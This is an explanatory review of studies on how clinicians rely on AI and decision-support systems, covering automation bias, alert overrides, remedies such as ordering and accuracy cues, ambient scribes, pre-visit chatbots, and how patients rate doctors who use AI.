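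Regulators have recommended that AI models come with explanations, partly so that users can catch errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital clinicians, who had to say whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model came with explanations based on the X-ray image, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points from the unaided level, and the difference of about two points could easily be due to chance. Those explanations belong to an earlier kind of software, but the result suggests that clinicians can't count on an explanation to protect them from a model's errors.

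*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

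Not all of those 14 points are automation bias in the strict sense. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so on three of them the other group not only received wrong advice but also missed any help that good advice would have given. A group with no advice would have separated the two effects.

With estimates on a scale, researchers can measure how far someone moves towards the advice. The *weight of advice* is

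(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the software gives 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5, because the pathologist moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the advice. The weight is 0 if someone ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. A weight of 0.5 is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own estimate, but people usually move only about 30% of the way.

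Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with software. The software's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. In about 7% of cases, an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after wrong advice, close to the 6% to 11% an earlier review found in other fields. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

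These percentages look low compared with those in the mammography study, partly because researchers calculate them from different sets of cases. CORA's users gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice, which is 35% of the cases in which that could happen but only 2% of all their decisions. The system's error rate matters just as much. In a randomised trial in lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 (0.2% of all readings), a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the error.

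Experiments that plant errors in a third or half of the cases show what clinicians do when the advice is wrong, but are little help in estimating how often wrong advice will harm patients. A more accurate system is not necessarily safer in every respect, because clinicians who have seen 50 correct results in a row have less reason to check the next one. Dratsch's group assumed this when they made the first ten suggestions in their experiment correct.

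### Why clinicians override alerts

The usual complaint about alerts is that clinicians reject too many of them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these warnings on average, and between 55% and 96% in individual studies.

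An *override* is a decision not to follow an alert, and it may be the right decision. If only one warning in ten concerns a real danger to the patient, a doctor who overrides the other nine has made no mistake. Studies have judged anywhere from 3.2% to more than 90% of overrides inappropriate. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 medication alerts of several kinds and found that clinicians overrode 82,889, or just over half. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* reports that about half of these overrides were appropriate. If so, clinicians wrongly overrode roughly a quarter of the alerts.

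Doctors sometimes override an alert to postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analyses an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of these cases they chose as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. All three are reasonable steps before changing treatment. But the chosen reason doesn't show whether the doctor followed through, and a busy doctor may pick whichever one closes the window fastest. O'Sullivan and colleagues similarly criticise "Will monitor", one of the most common reasons in their review, because it reveals little about why the doctor rejected the warning.

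In other cases clinicians know something that the rule doesn't include. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a drug before, but about 4% when the patient had not. Having taken the drug without trouble is some evidence against the warning, although harm from these drugs can build up over time.

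Some alerts reach the wrong person or come at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital where software prompted physicians to check a new patient's home medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part of the task, so the physicians could do nothing useful except close the message.

Each false or useless alert may also weaken the response to the next one, an effect usually called *alert fatigue*. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding becomes a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true warnings along with false ones. Direct evidence for alert fatigue is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests, because a high override rate could equally mean that clinicians were right to override most of the alerts. *Integrating clinical decision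 support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, cites a study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10. But nurses with more alerts probably also had sicker patients and less time.

### Which remedies work?

A popular proposal is for clinicians to form their own view before seeing the advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse among 70 US physicians in the winter of 2024–25. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% on written diagnostic cases, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%. The difference could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points).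 On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

When the physician went first, the model's diagnoses were less independent of the physician's. Physicians in that group pasted their answers in along with the case. Although the model had instructions to disregard them, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% when the model went first. A developer could prevent this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and showing the result only after the physician has answered.

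Everett's group planted no errors, so the trial shows how the order affects accuracy when the advice is mostly good, but not whether doctors who have already formed a view are better at resisting bad advice. Among the physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the model and fell in 8%. CORA's users also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and many of them still gave up right answers, so thinking first may help but doesn't reliably prevent this.

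Decision-support systems could also give less definite advice, so that the clinician has to choose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 critical-care physicians to decide on fluids and on drugs to raise blood pressure in difficult cases. The physicians saw a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. An expert panel had rated every possible choice beforehand.

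Physicians who saw the single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those shown options to consider, 42.9% for those shown options to avoid and 47.1% for those given no advice. The single-recommendation group's lead was statistically significant only over the group shown options to avoid. A physician who always followed the recommendations would have been right in only 31.8% of cases.

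Physicians who saw the recommendations copied the recommended treatment more often than unaided physicians chose it, whether it was good or bad. But when it was bad, many adjusted it rather than rejecting it outright, choosing a treatment with slightly more or less fluid or drug. These choices were far more often optimal than choices further from the recommendation. Several physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. The two measures of reliance don't capture these adjustments because they count only whether someone adopts the advice or keeps their own answer, so they suit a question with one right answer better than a choice of dose.

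The form of an explanation may also affect clinicians' accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. For those who saw only a diagnosis or a ranked list of five diagnoses, the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

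Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when GPT-4 gave them a ranked list of diagnoses, which is roughly what DXplain has offered since the 1980s. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound. They followed a wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases when it came with step-by-step reasoning and in 25% to 31% when it came with no explanation, so the reasoning didn't make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared when Spitzer's group looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The experiment is therefore a good argument against giving doctors a ranked list, but a weaker argument for showing them the reasoning.

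Warning clinicians about particular answers has better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating marked red, amber or green, which averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

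This is the most direct trial evidence for any of the remedies, because the physicians faced advice that the researchers knew was wrong. The trial tested both cues together, so either could account for the result. Other models may also spot an error that a researcher inserts into one model's answer more easily than an error they all make. If all the models made the same error, the light would be green, and physicians might check even less than they would without the light.

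The evidence on training is thinner. Physicians who had taken the 20-hour course were still misled by planted errors, but everyone in that trial had taken it, so they might have done worse without it. A trial that gave the course to half the physicians and planted errors for all of them would be simple to run. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that few studies have evaluated automation bias at that stage of training. Google's pathologists did better when they remembered a specific rule about when to rely on the system, but that comparison was not randomised.

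For alerts, the obvious remedy is to show fewer and interrupt clinicians only for serious dangers. Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding the most serious ones, and using software that learns which alerts a prescriber ignores. The July 2026 review describes all three as feasible in single-site studies. The last needs care because the software would stop showing a sound warning that a doctor habitually ignores.

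*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives figures from one hospital that ranks its alerts. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54.2%, and simple reminders stopped 1%. Doctors disregarded all but 517 of the 52,146 reminders. The hospital did not assign the levels at random, and a mandatory alert leaves the doctor little choice, so the 96.9% figure doesn't show that doctors agreed with the mandatory alerts.

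## How does a system change the consultation?

In most experiments on reliance, a clinician works alone on a case at a screen. In a consultation, a patient may be describing a pain while the clinician reads an alert. Researchers who study such consultations describe the computer as a third party in a conversation that used to have two. The clinician divides attention between the patient and the screen, and what the software requires can affect who speaks, when and about what.

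*Can health technologies be "care optimizers"?*, a philosophical paper, argues that a decision-support system changes the structure of the relationship between patient and clinician, whereas a third person, such as a nurse or relative, often leaves it intact. This can't be true of every system, because patients don't always know that one is being used. In *Understanding implementation and usefulness of electronic clinical decision support (eCDS) for melanoma*, Pannebakker, Mills and colleagues (2019) interviewed 14 English patients whose general practitioners (GPs) had used an electronic checklist on a suspicious mole. None of the patients was aware of the checklist. Some GPs thought it most useful during the consultation, for making decisions, and others afterwards, for the record or the referral.

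When doctors use the computer in front of the patient, they often talk at the same time. Helou, Abou-Khalil and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Classification of Screen Gaze and Dialogue in Doctor-Patient-Computer Interactions*, wrote a program that sorts video by whether the doctor is looking at the screen and whether anyone is speaking. In their test videos, five doctors acting out short consultations spent about 30% of the time looking at the screen during conversation and about 6% looking at it in silence. In real visits, computer use varies with the subject. In a study by Chan and colleagues, cited by Helou's group, doctors spent half as much time on the computer when the visit had a psychological component.

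### The London simulation

The most detailed test of how a diagnostic system affects consultations took place in a mock surgery at King's College London. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 GPs each saw 12 standardised patients, actors trained to present the same case to every doctor. Each GP saw six of them using the record software they used at work and, an average of 11 days later, the other six using a prototype decision-support system built into that software. The researchers matched the two sets of cases for difficulty and swapped them between GPs, so each case came up equally often with and without the system.

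The prototype's design is based on the idea that a doctor's first thoughts strongly influence the final diagnosis. In an earlier study, Kostopoulou and colleagues asked GPs to think aloud, and those who did not mention cancer after reading a short description of the patient were less likely to diagnose it at the end. The prototype therefore offered its suggestions before the doctor had asked anything. When the GP entered the reason for the visit, such as abdominal pain, a list of 16 to 22 possible diagnoses appeared, with the common ones first. The GP could click on a diagnosis to see its typical symptoms and mark each as present or absent, or could search for a symptom by typing its first letters. As the GP coded more findings, the program reordered the list.

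| Outcome | Usual software | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 101 of 204 (49.5%) | 119 of 204 (58.3%) |
| Appropriate management | 121 of 204 (59.3%) | 135 of 204 (66.2%) |
| Findings coded per consultation | 1.64 | 12.35 |
| Tests ordered per consultation | 2.51 | 2.83 |
| Length in minutes | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Patient satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The differences in tests and consultation length were not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for length runs from 17 seconds shorter to 100 seconds longer, and GPs with ten-minute appointments would notice an extra 100 seconds.

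The GPs always used the system in the second session, so that experience with it could not affect their unaided performance. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice with the actors and the room. Kostopoulou and colleagues checked whether GPs got better from one patient to the next within each session, found no significant trend, and concluded that the system alone was responsible, but their check was too weak to support that conclusion. In the first session, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by an estimated 10% with each patient, and the true figure could be anything from a 6% fall to a 28% rise. A 10% rise per patient, if it were real and lasted, would add up to 77% over six patients, while the whole difference between the sessions was 41%. Still, GPs with a median of nearly ten years in practice seem unlikely to become much better at diagnosis after six cases.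 In an earlier online experiment with a separate control group, GPs who saw a list at the outset were right in 69% of cases, compared with 63% for the others. The system probably did help, but the simulation can't show by how much.

The lists may also have been better than those a working product would produce. The prototype covered only three complaints, and academic GPs had compiled its suggestions for these 12 cases with the help of DXplain and another commercial program.

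### Why the questions changed

For *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation*, Porat, Delaney and Kostopoulou (2017) interviewed the same GPs after each session. About three-quarters found the system helpful in at least some cases, and 16 of the 34 said it had reminded them to ask something or to ask more targeted questions. But half felt it had changed their consulting style, and one called the experience "unsettling and confusing".

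The prototype encouraged closed questions because of how GPs had to enter findings. In the first session, 73.5% of the GPs wrote nothing until the end of the consultation, so they could listen, decide what the problem was, and then type a summary in their own words. The prototype could reorder its list only if the GP entered findings while the patient was still talking, and it accepted each finding only as a code marked present or absent. A closed question, such as "Have you noticed any blood in your stool?", is the quickest way to get that kind of answer. The answer to an open prompt such as "Tell me about the pain" may contain several findings or none, and the GP has to translate it into codes while the patient waits. One GP said they would normally have asked more open questions, and thought the new style was good for the doctor but "weird" for the patient.

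A GP who works through a list of closed questions is less likely to forget to ask about blood in the stool, and the record will show if the patient said no. Kostopoulou and colleagues add that notes written after the decision tend to contain whatever fits the diagnosis, so recording findings earlier could make the record less biased. But a patient who only answers questions may never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The simulation could hardly detect such omissions, because the patients were actors following scripts.

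The actors remarked that the GP was looking at the computer more than at them in 15% of consultations with the system and 3% of those without it. Yet their satisfaction scores were the same with and without it, including those for the depth of the relationship. Perhaps they didn't mind much, or perhaps an average over 18 questions is not sensitive enough to detect the effect of a few minutes of lost eye contact. Real patients with something embarrassing to say might mind more.

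Thirteen GPs felt that the system had slowed them down, mostly because they had to find the right code for each symptom. Their consultations did take longer with the system, averaging 15.5 minutes compared with 13.5 without it. Several GPs asked why the program couldn't read what they typed.

### Looking at the screen together

The London system advised the doctor, and the patient had no part in using it. Other systems give the two something to look at together. Kaner, Heaven and colleagues (2007), in *Medical communication and technology*, filmed 29 consultations in the north-east of England about whether to take warfarin, a blood thinner that lowers the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. In one group, the doctor gave advice from paper guidelines. In the second, doctor and patient used a computer program that showed the patient's own risks and benefits. In the third, the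 program also worked out how much the patient would dislike each outcome, using a *standard gamble*, in which people say what risk of death they would accept to avoid living with a condition, such as the effects of a stroke.

The median consultation took 21 minutes with the guidelines, 31 with the simpler program and 44 with the longer one. The standard gamble took about a third of the longest consultations, and patients found it so difficult that the researchers stopped using that version early. The programs also lengthened the end of the visit, when doctors printed summaries or explained what the computer was for.

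The two programs were meant to help patients share in the decision. But in the ten minutes before the decision, doctors produced 65% and 64% of all utterances with the programs and 60% with the guidelines, a difference that could be chance. Doctors and patients both looked at the programs more than at the paper guidelines. The doctor with the guidelines paused most and smiled and nodded least, but one doctor conducted all the consultations in each group, so this may reflect his manner more than the guidelines. For the same reason, the study can't fully separate a program's effect on the length of the consultation from the pace of the doctor who used it.

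The comparison with London suggests that a computer's effect on time depends on the work it adds. The London prototype moved the GPs' note-taking earlier in the visit, whereas the warfarin programs added explanations and exercises that aren't part of an ordinary consultation.

In everyday practice, doctors seldom show patients the screen. Milne, Huby and colleagues reviewed videos of 114 consultations with nine British GPs (*Does sharing the electronic health record in the consultation enhance patient involvement?*, 2014). In 18 (16%), the doctor and patient looked at the screen together and talked about what was on it. In another 26, the patient looked at the screen but neither mentioned it.

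Milne's group found that doctors and patients shared the screen for three purposes. Doctors used it to convince patients. For example, one GP who wanted to prescribe the diabetes drug metformin pointed to a graph showing that the patient's kidney function had never fallen below 52; the drug is considered safe above 30. Both doctors and patients used the screen to translate between medical and everyday language. More rarely, patients used it to check that the record was right, which was the only use that questioned the doctor's account. Most of those interviewed regarded the screen as the doctor's territory. Pearce and colleagues had argued from an earlier video study that patients gain power when they bring the screen into the conversation. Milne's findings suggest that this depends on who turns to the screen and why, since a graph can also make it harder for patients to disagree.

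Pictures may be easier to share with patients than records. Breitbart, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Improved patient satisfaction and diagnostic accuracy in skin diseases*, had German GPs examine 31 patients with skin conditions, with or without a tablet program that suggests diagnoses and shows photographs of them. Patients saw images in 70% of consultations with the program and 13% of those without it. They gave the doctor top marks for involving them in decisions in 39% of consultations with the program and 23% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Overall satisfaction was the same, and the median consultation lasted ten minutes either way. Each patient saw several doctors, first with the program and a week later without it, so patients' standards may have shifted in between.

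### Software that reads or records

A language model can read notes in the clinician's own words, which removes the London GPs' main complaint, but the clinician still has to write them during the consultation, as those GPs did. Some of the clinicians who used AI Consult in Nairobi usually finished their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. Korom and colleagues report that Penda coached its staff to write during the visit and to wait for AI Consult's comments before taking the next step, which was a major change for some of them.

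An *ambient scribe* records the conversation and drafts the note from it. A scribe that only writes notes gives no advice, so it is not a decision-support system. But it could supply such a system with information that nobody has to type, and its use shows how a visit changes without typing.

The best measurements of AI scribes show modest gains. Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers sit in on and time 169 consultations by nine hospital doctors in Singapore. With the scribe, doctors looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation, compared with 69.6% without it. They spent 4.5 minutes on documentation instead of 5.3, but consultations were no shorter. The doctors were experienced users and chose which of their clinics were observed with the scribe and which without, so the figures probably show the tool at its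 best.

Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 535 consultations by 12 Dutch GPs and trainees before and after they started using an ambient scribe. Documentation took 43 seconds less per consultation, but neither total length nor patients' ratings changed significantly. Nearly all of the GPs said that they had hardly typed in front of patients anyway, so the scribe could do little to increase their attention to patients. Some had previously typed while the patient undressed for an examination, and now had nothing to do during that time. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of an American rollout, also found no change in patient satisfaction.

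Scribes seem to have a clearer effect on what people say. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto and watched five of them at work. Because the software only picks up sound, doctors had begun to describe their examinations aloud. When a doctor bent a patient's knee, the patient now heard what the doctor had found, where once she would have heard only a "huh". Ten of the 17 thought this helped patients understand. Eleven said conversations could move more freely between topics. They had previously taken a patient's problems one at a time to keep their notes in order, so record-keeping had influenced the order of questions long before any system gave advice.

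Speaking for the record also has drawbacks. A doctor who finds a hard, fixed lump in a breast will write "concerning" in the notes but may not want to say it to the patient yet. A good note also lists everything that is absent, which sounds odd in conversation. One of the Dutch GPs had cut down on small talk because it made the summaries worse. Patients may hold back too. Seven of the Toronto doctors described or suspected this, and one recalled a man who wanted the scribe off for a sensitive matter even after the doctor had promised to delete the recording. Most of the Dutch patients said that being recorded would not inhibit them, but patients who agree to an interview about a recording device are probably less worried than others. Asking for consent also takes time. One Toronto doctor estimated two to five minutes with new patients, in visits of 10 to 15 minutes.

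Some doctors found that typing had helped them think. One in Toronto used to notice from a short note that they hadn't asked a group of questions, and could still ask them before the patient left. A Dutch GP described summarising as a part of clinical reasoning that the tool might take away. Five of the Toronto doctors also remembered their patients less well afterwards. These are impressions from a few people, and neither study tested whether diagnoses suffered.

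The most important weakness for decision support is that the recording leaves out information. One Toronto doctor discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a woman who had metastatic cancer. Both knew about the cancer, so neither mentioned it, and it did not appear in the note. A system that advised on the weight loss from that note alone would lack the main fact about the patient. In the Dutch study, notes made with the scribe had longer plans but about 20% fewer symptoms, which are what a diagnostic system needs most.

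### Interviews before the visit

Software can also question patients itself before they see the doctor. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot, PreA, at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. PreA asked patients about their history and sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The final analysis covered 2,069 patients, who used PreA alone, used it with help from staff, or saw the specialist without it.

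Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average after patients had used the PreA chatbot alone, 76 seconds less than the 4.41 minutes without it. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so they spent longer overall describing their problems. They still rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 out of 5 against 3.44) and the doctor as more attentive. Patients may well describe their problems better after rehearsing with the chatbot. But they knew whether they had used it, which may have raised their ratings, and doctors in the comparison group received a report with only the patient's age and sex.

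Tao's group also looked for signs that the doctors had copied the chatbot's conclusions. A program did no better than chance at identifying from the doctors' notes which patients had used PreA. This is somewhat reassuring, but roughly a quarter to a third of the notes the researchers compared with PreA's reports had no entry for the history, the diagnosis or the tests. Such sparse notes might not show a change in how doctors reached their decisions.

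*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat. A hundred patients in Boston used it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, while a physician watched over a video link. AMIE told the patients about possible diagnoses, and their clinicians received the transcript and a summary. In interviews, ten of the clinicians said the visit had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, leaving more time for advice and treatment planning. They compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student.

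The clinicians returned 60 questionnaires about individual visits. In 16 of these (27%), they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary. In 57% of the rest, they thought the interview had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what they would have done without the interview. The supervising physician also talked to each patient after the chat and corrected any errors, which may partly explain why patients arrived well prepared.

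A clinician who verifies a history instead of taking one starts with facts they did not select and, with AMIE, a list of diagnoses. The London system used first impressions to get GPs to consider diagnoses they might have missed, but a pre-visit list can influence clinicians in the same way even when it is wrong. AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its first suggestion was right in only 56%. Some of the supervising physicians warned that clinicians might settle on its suggestions too early.

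The interviews also showed that the reason a patient gives when booking may not be their real concern. Two patients had to leave the study during the chat because their real concern, pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other, was one that the study excluded. Neither had given it as the reason for the appointment. In London, the list of diagnoses depended on the reason given at booking.

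## How do patients respond, and what happens when they bring their own AI?

The English patients whose GPs used an electronic checklist to assess a suspicious mole didn't know about the checklist, so it couldn't change what they thought of their doctors. Psychologists have studied how people respond when they do know. In most of their experiments, people read a vignette (a description of a doctor or a visit), imagine themselves as the patient and rate the doctor.

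### Ratings of imagined doctors

Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, ran four experiments on how people rate doctors who use decision-support systems. In the first two, students imagined having a possible ankle fracture or a possible blood clot in a deep vein. The doctor used no system, an unspecified one, or one from a prestigious medical centre. In the third, 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room each rated one of the same three kinds of doctor, assigned at random. In the fourth, 131 medical students rated a doctor who worked without a system, followed its recommendation, or treated more or less aggressively than it recommended. In all four experiments, participants rated the doctor without a system highest for diagnostic ability.

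In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) tested whether people simply think less of a doctor who needs help. Participants rated a doctor who consulted a specialist colleague about as highly as one who worked alone, and rated only the doctor who used the computer lower.

Later experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements were identical except that some didn't mention AI and others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.32 when it mentioned AI for administration, and about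 3.15 for diagnosis or treatment. Ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy were also 0.14 to 0.28 points lower when the advertisement mentioned AI.

The largest of these differences is about 0.4 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the plain advertisement would rate the doctor higher than one who saw the AI version about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The penalty is therefore small, and many people would still choose the doctor who uses AI.

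*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 1,030 US adults, found somewhat larger penalties for AI use, roughly 0.4 standard deviations for warmth and 0.55 for willingness to make an appointment. But this time the comparison was with a doctor who advertised *never* using AI. Some people may find that promise attractive in itself, which would widen the gap. The penalty was larger among people under 45, so it may not disappear as a generation used to AI grows older, although this analysis was not planned in advance.

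### What the doctor uses the system for

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that varied how a doctor used AI. Participants in Germany each imagined four visits to an eye clinic. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, the doctor read retinal images without AI, with AI that highlighted features, or with AI that also suggested a diagnosis. Trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Only the drop with a suggested diagnosis was statistically significant.

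Many participants wrote that they worried about doctors relying too much on the AI, and some wanted the doctor to form a view before seeing its suggestion. The second experiment, with 570 participants, tested this approach.

| How the imagined doctor worked | Trust in the decisions (out of 7) | Willingness to follow the advice (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlighted features, seen together with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
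| AI highlighted features, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, seen together with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Trust was lowest when the doctor saw the suggested diagnosis from the start. When the doctor gave an assessment first, trust was about as high as without AI. Highlighting raised trust above the level for a doctor without AI, an effect that was not clear in the first experiment.

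The participants' reasoning is sensible, but the order patients prefer, in which the doctor decides before consulting the AI, isn't enough to prevent errors. In the trial by Everett's group, physicians who answered before consulting GPT-4 were no more accurate than those who saw its analysis first. Patients may be reassured by an order that makes little difference to the quality of the decision.

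The eye-clinic participants were also a narrow group. Their average age was about 25, and most were women and part-time students. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 189 of the 850 people who started the second experiment because they could not say correctly how the doctor had used AI. The pattern was much the same when they were included. But more than a fifth of readers missed this detail in a short text, so patients who are worried about their sight may miss it too.

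### People who have just seen a doctor

In the London simulation, actors who had just been through a consultation were equally satisfied whether or not the GP had used a decision-support system. Porat and colleagues contrast this result with the earlier experiments, which they describe as studies of students reading hypothetical scenarios. That description omits the 74 real patients in the waiting room, although they also rated an imaginary visit.

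Both results could be right. Someone reading an advertisement knows almost nothing about the doctor, so one sentence about AI has a large effect on their opinion. After a consultation, a patient can also judge whether the doctor listened and explained things well. The questions differed too, since Arkes's group was mainly interested in diagnostic ability, while the actors rated the whole consultation. An actor with an invented illness has little reason to worry about a wrong diagnosis. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would tell a randomly chosen half of a clinic's patients that their doctor had used a system, then compare their ratings and later behaviour with those of the other half.

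Patients' comments in discussions are closer to the London result. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, most participants said their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and many took it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. They often had in mind a doctor they had known for years. The German vignettes deliberately described an unfamiliar doctor, so the penalty may apply mainly to doctors the patient doesn't know. People may also underestimate how much a label affects them.

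Patients may also react to whether the doctor follows the system's advice. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, asked 730 UK adults to imagine a visit in which a system recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. Participants were more satisfied, and more likely to recommend the doctor, when the doctor followed the advice. This could discourage doctors from overriding bad advice in front of patients. But following the advice also meant getting the test, which participants may have wanted even without the system's recommendation.

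A system designed to avoid tests may achieve less if patients still want them. Drogt and colleagues interviewed the cardiologists and 20 Dutch heart patients about the system for ruling out coronary artery disease. Many in both groups doubted that a low risk score would reassure patients enough, and thought patients might choose to have a scan anyway.

### Should doctors tell patients?

One argument for telling patients is that they have a right to know how their doctor reached a recommendation before they agree to it. Another is that they can help catch errors. A patient who knows that a risk estimate came only from the hospital record can mention treatment she had abroad. Participants in the German experiments also asked for more information about the AI, what it had found, and how the doctor had used it.

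The argument against disclosure is that it could harm patients if the word "AI" makes them trust sound advice less. The evidence for this is limited, because willingness to follow the advice changed less than trust did in the German experiments. In the first, willingness didn't differ significantly between the groups. In the second, it was lowest when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis from the start, but not significantly lower than without AI. However, all the vignettes described worrying findings that needed action, and people might more readily ignore a doctor who told them that nothing was wrong.

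There are also practical objections to disclosing AI use. Doctors don't announce every reference work they open, and a patient learns nothing about her own case from a notice that "this clinic uses AI". If the results with advertisements carry over to real choices, a doctor who discloses would also be at a disadvantage against competitors who don't. A law requiring every doctor to disclose would remove that disadvantage.

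Italy's Law 132 of 2025 recognises patients' right to information about the use of AI in their care and leaves the decision with medical professionals, according to Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*. They interpret it, together with a 2017 law, as requiring a meaningful explanation within the consent process rather than a general notice about technology.

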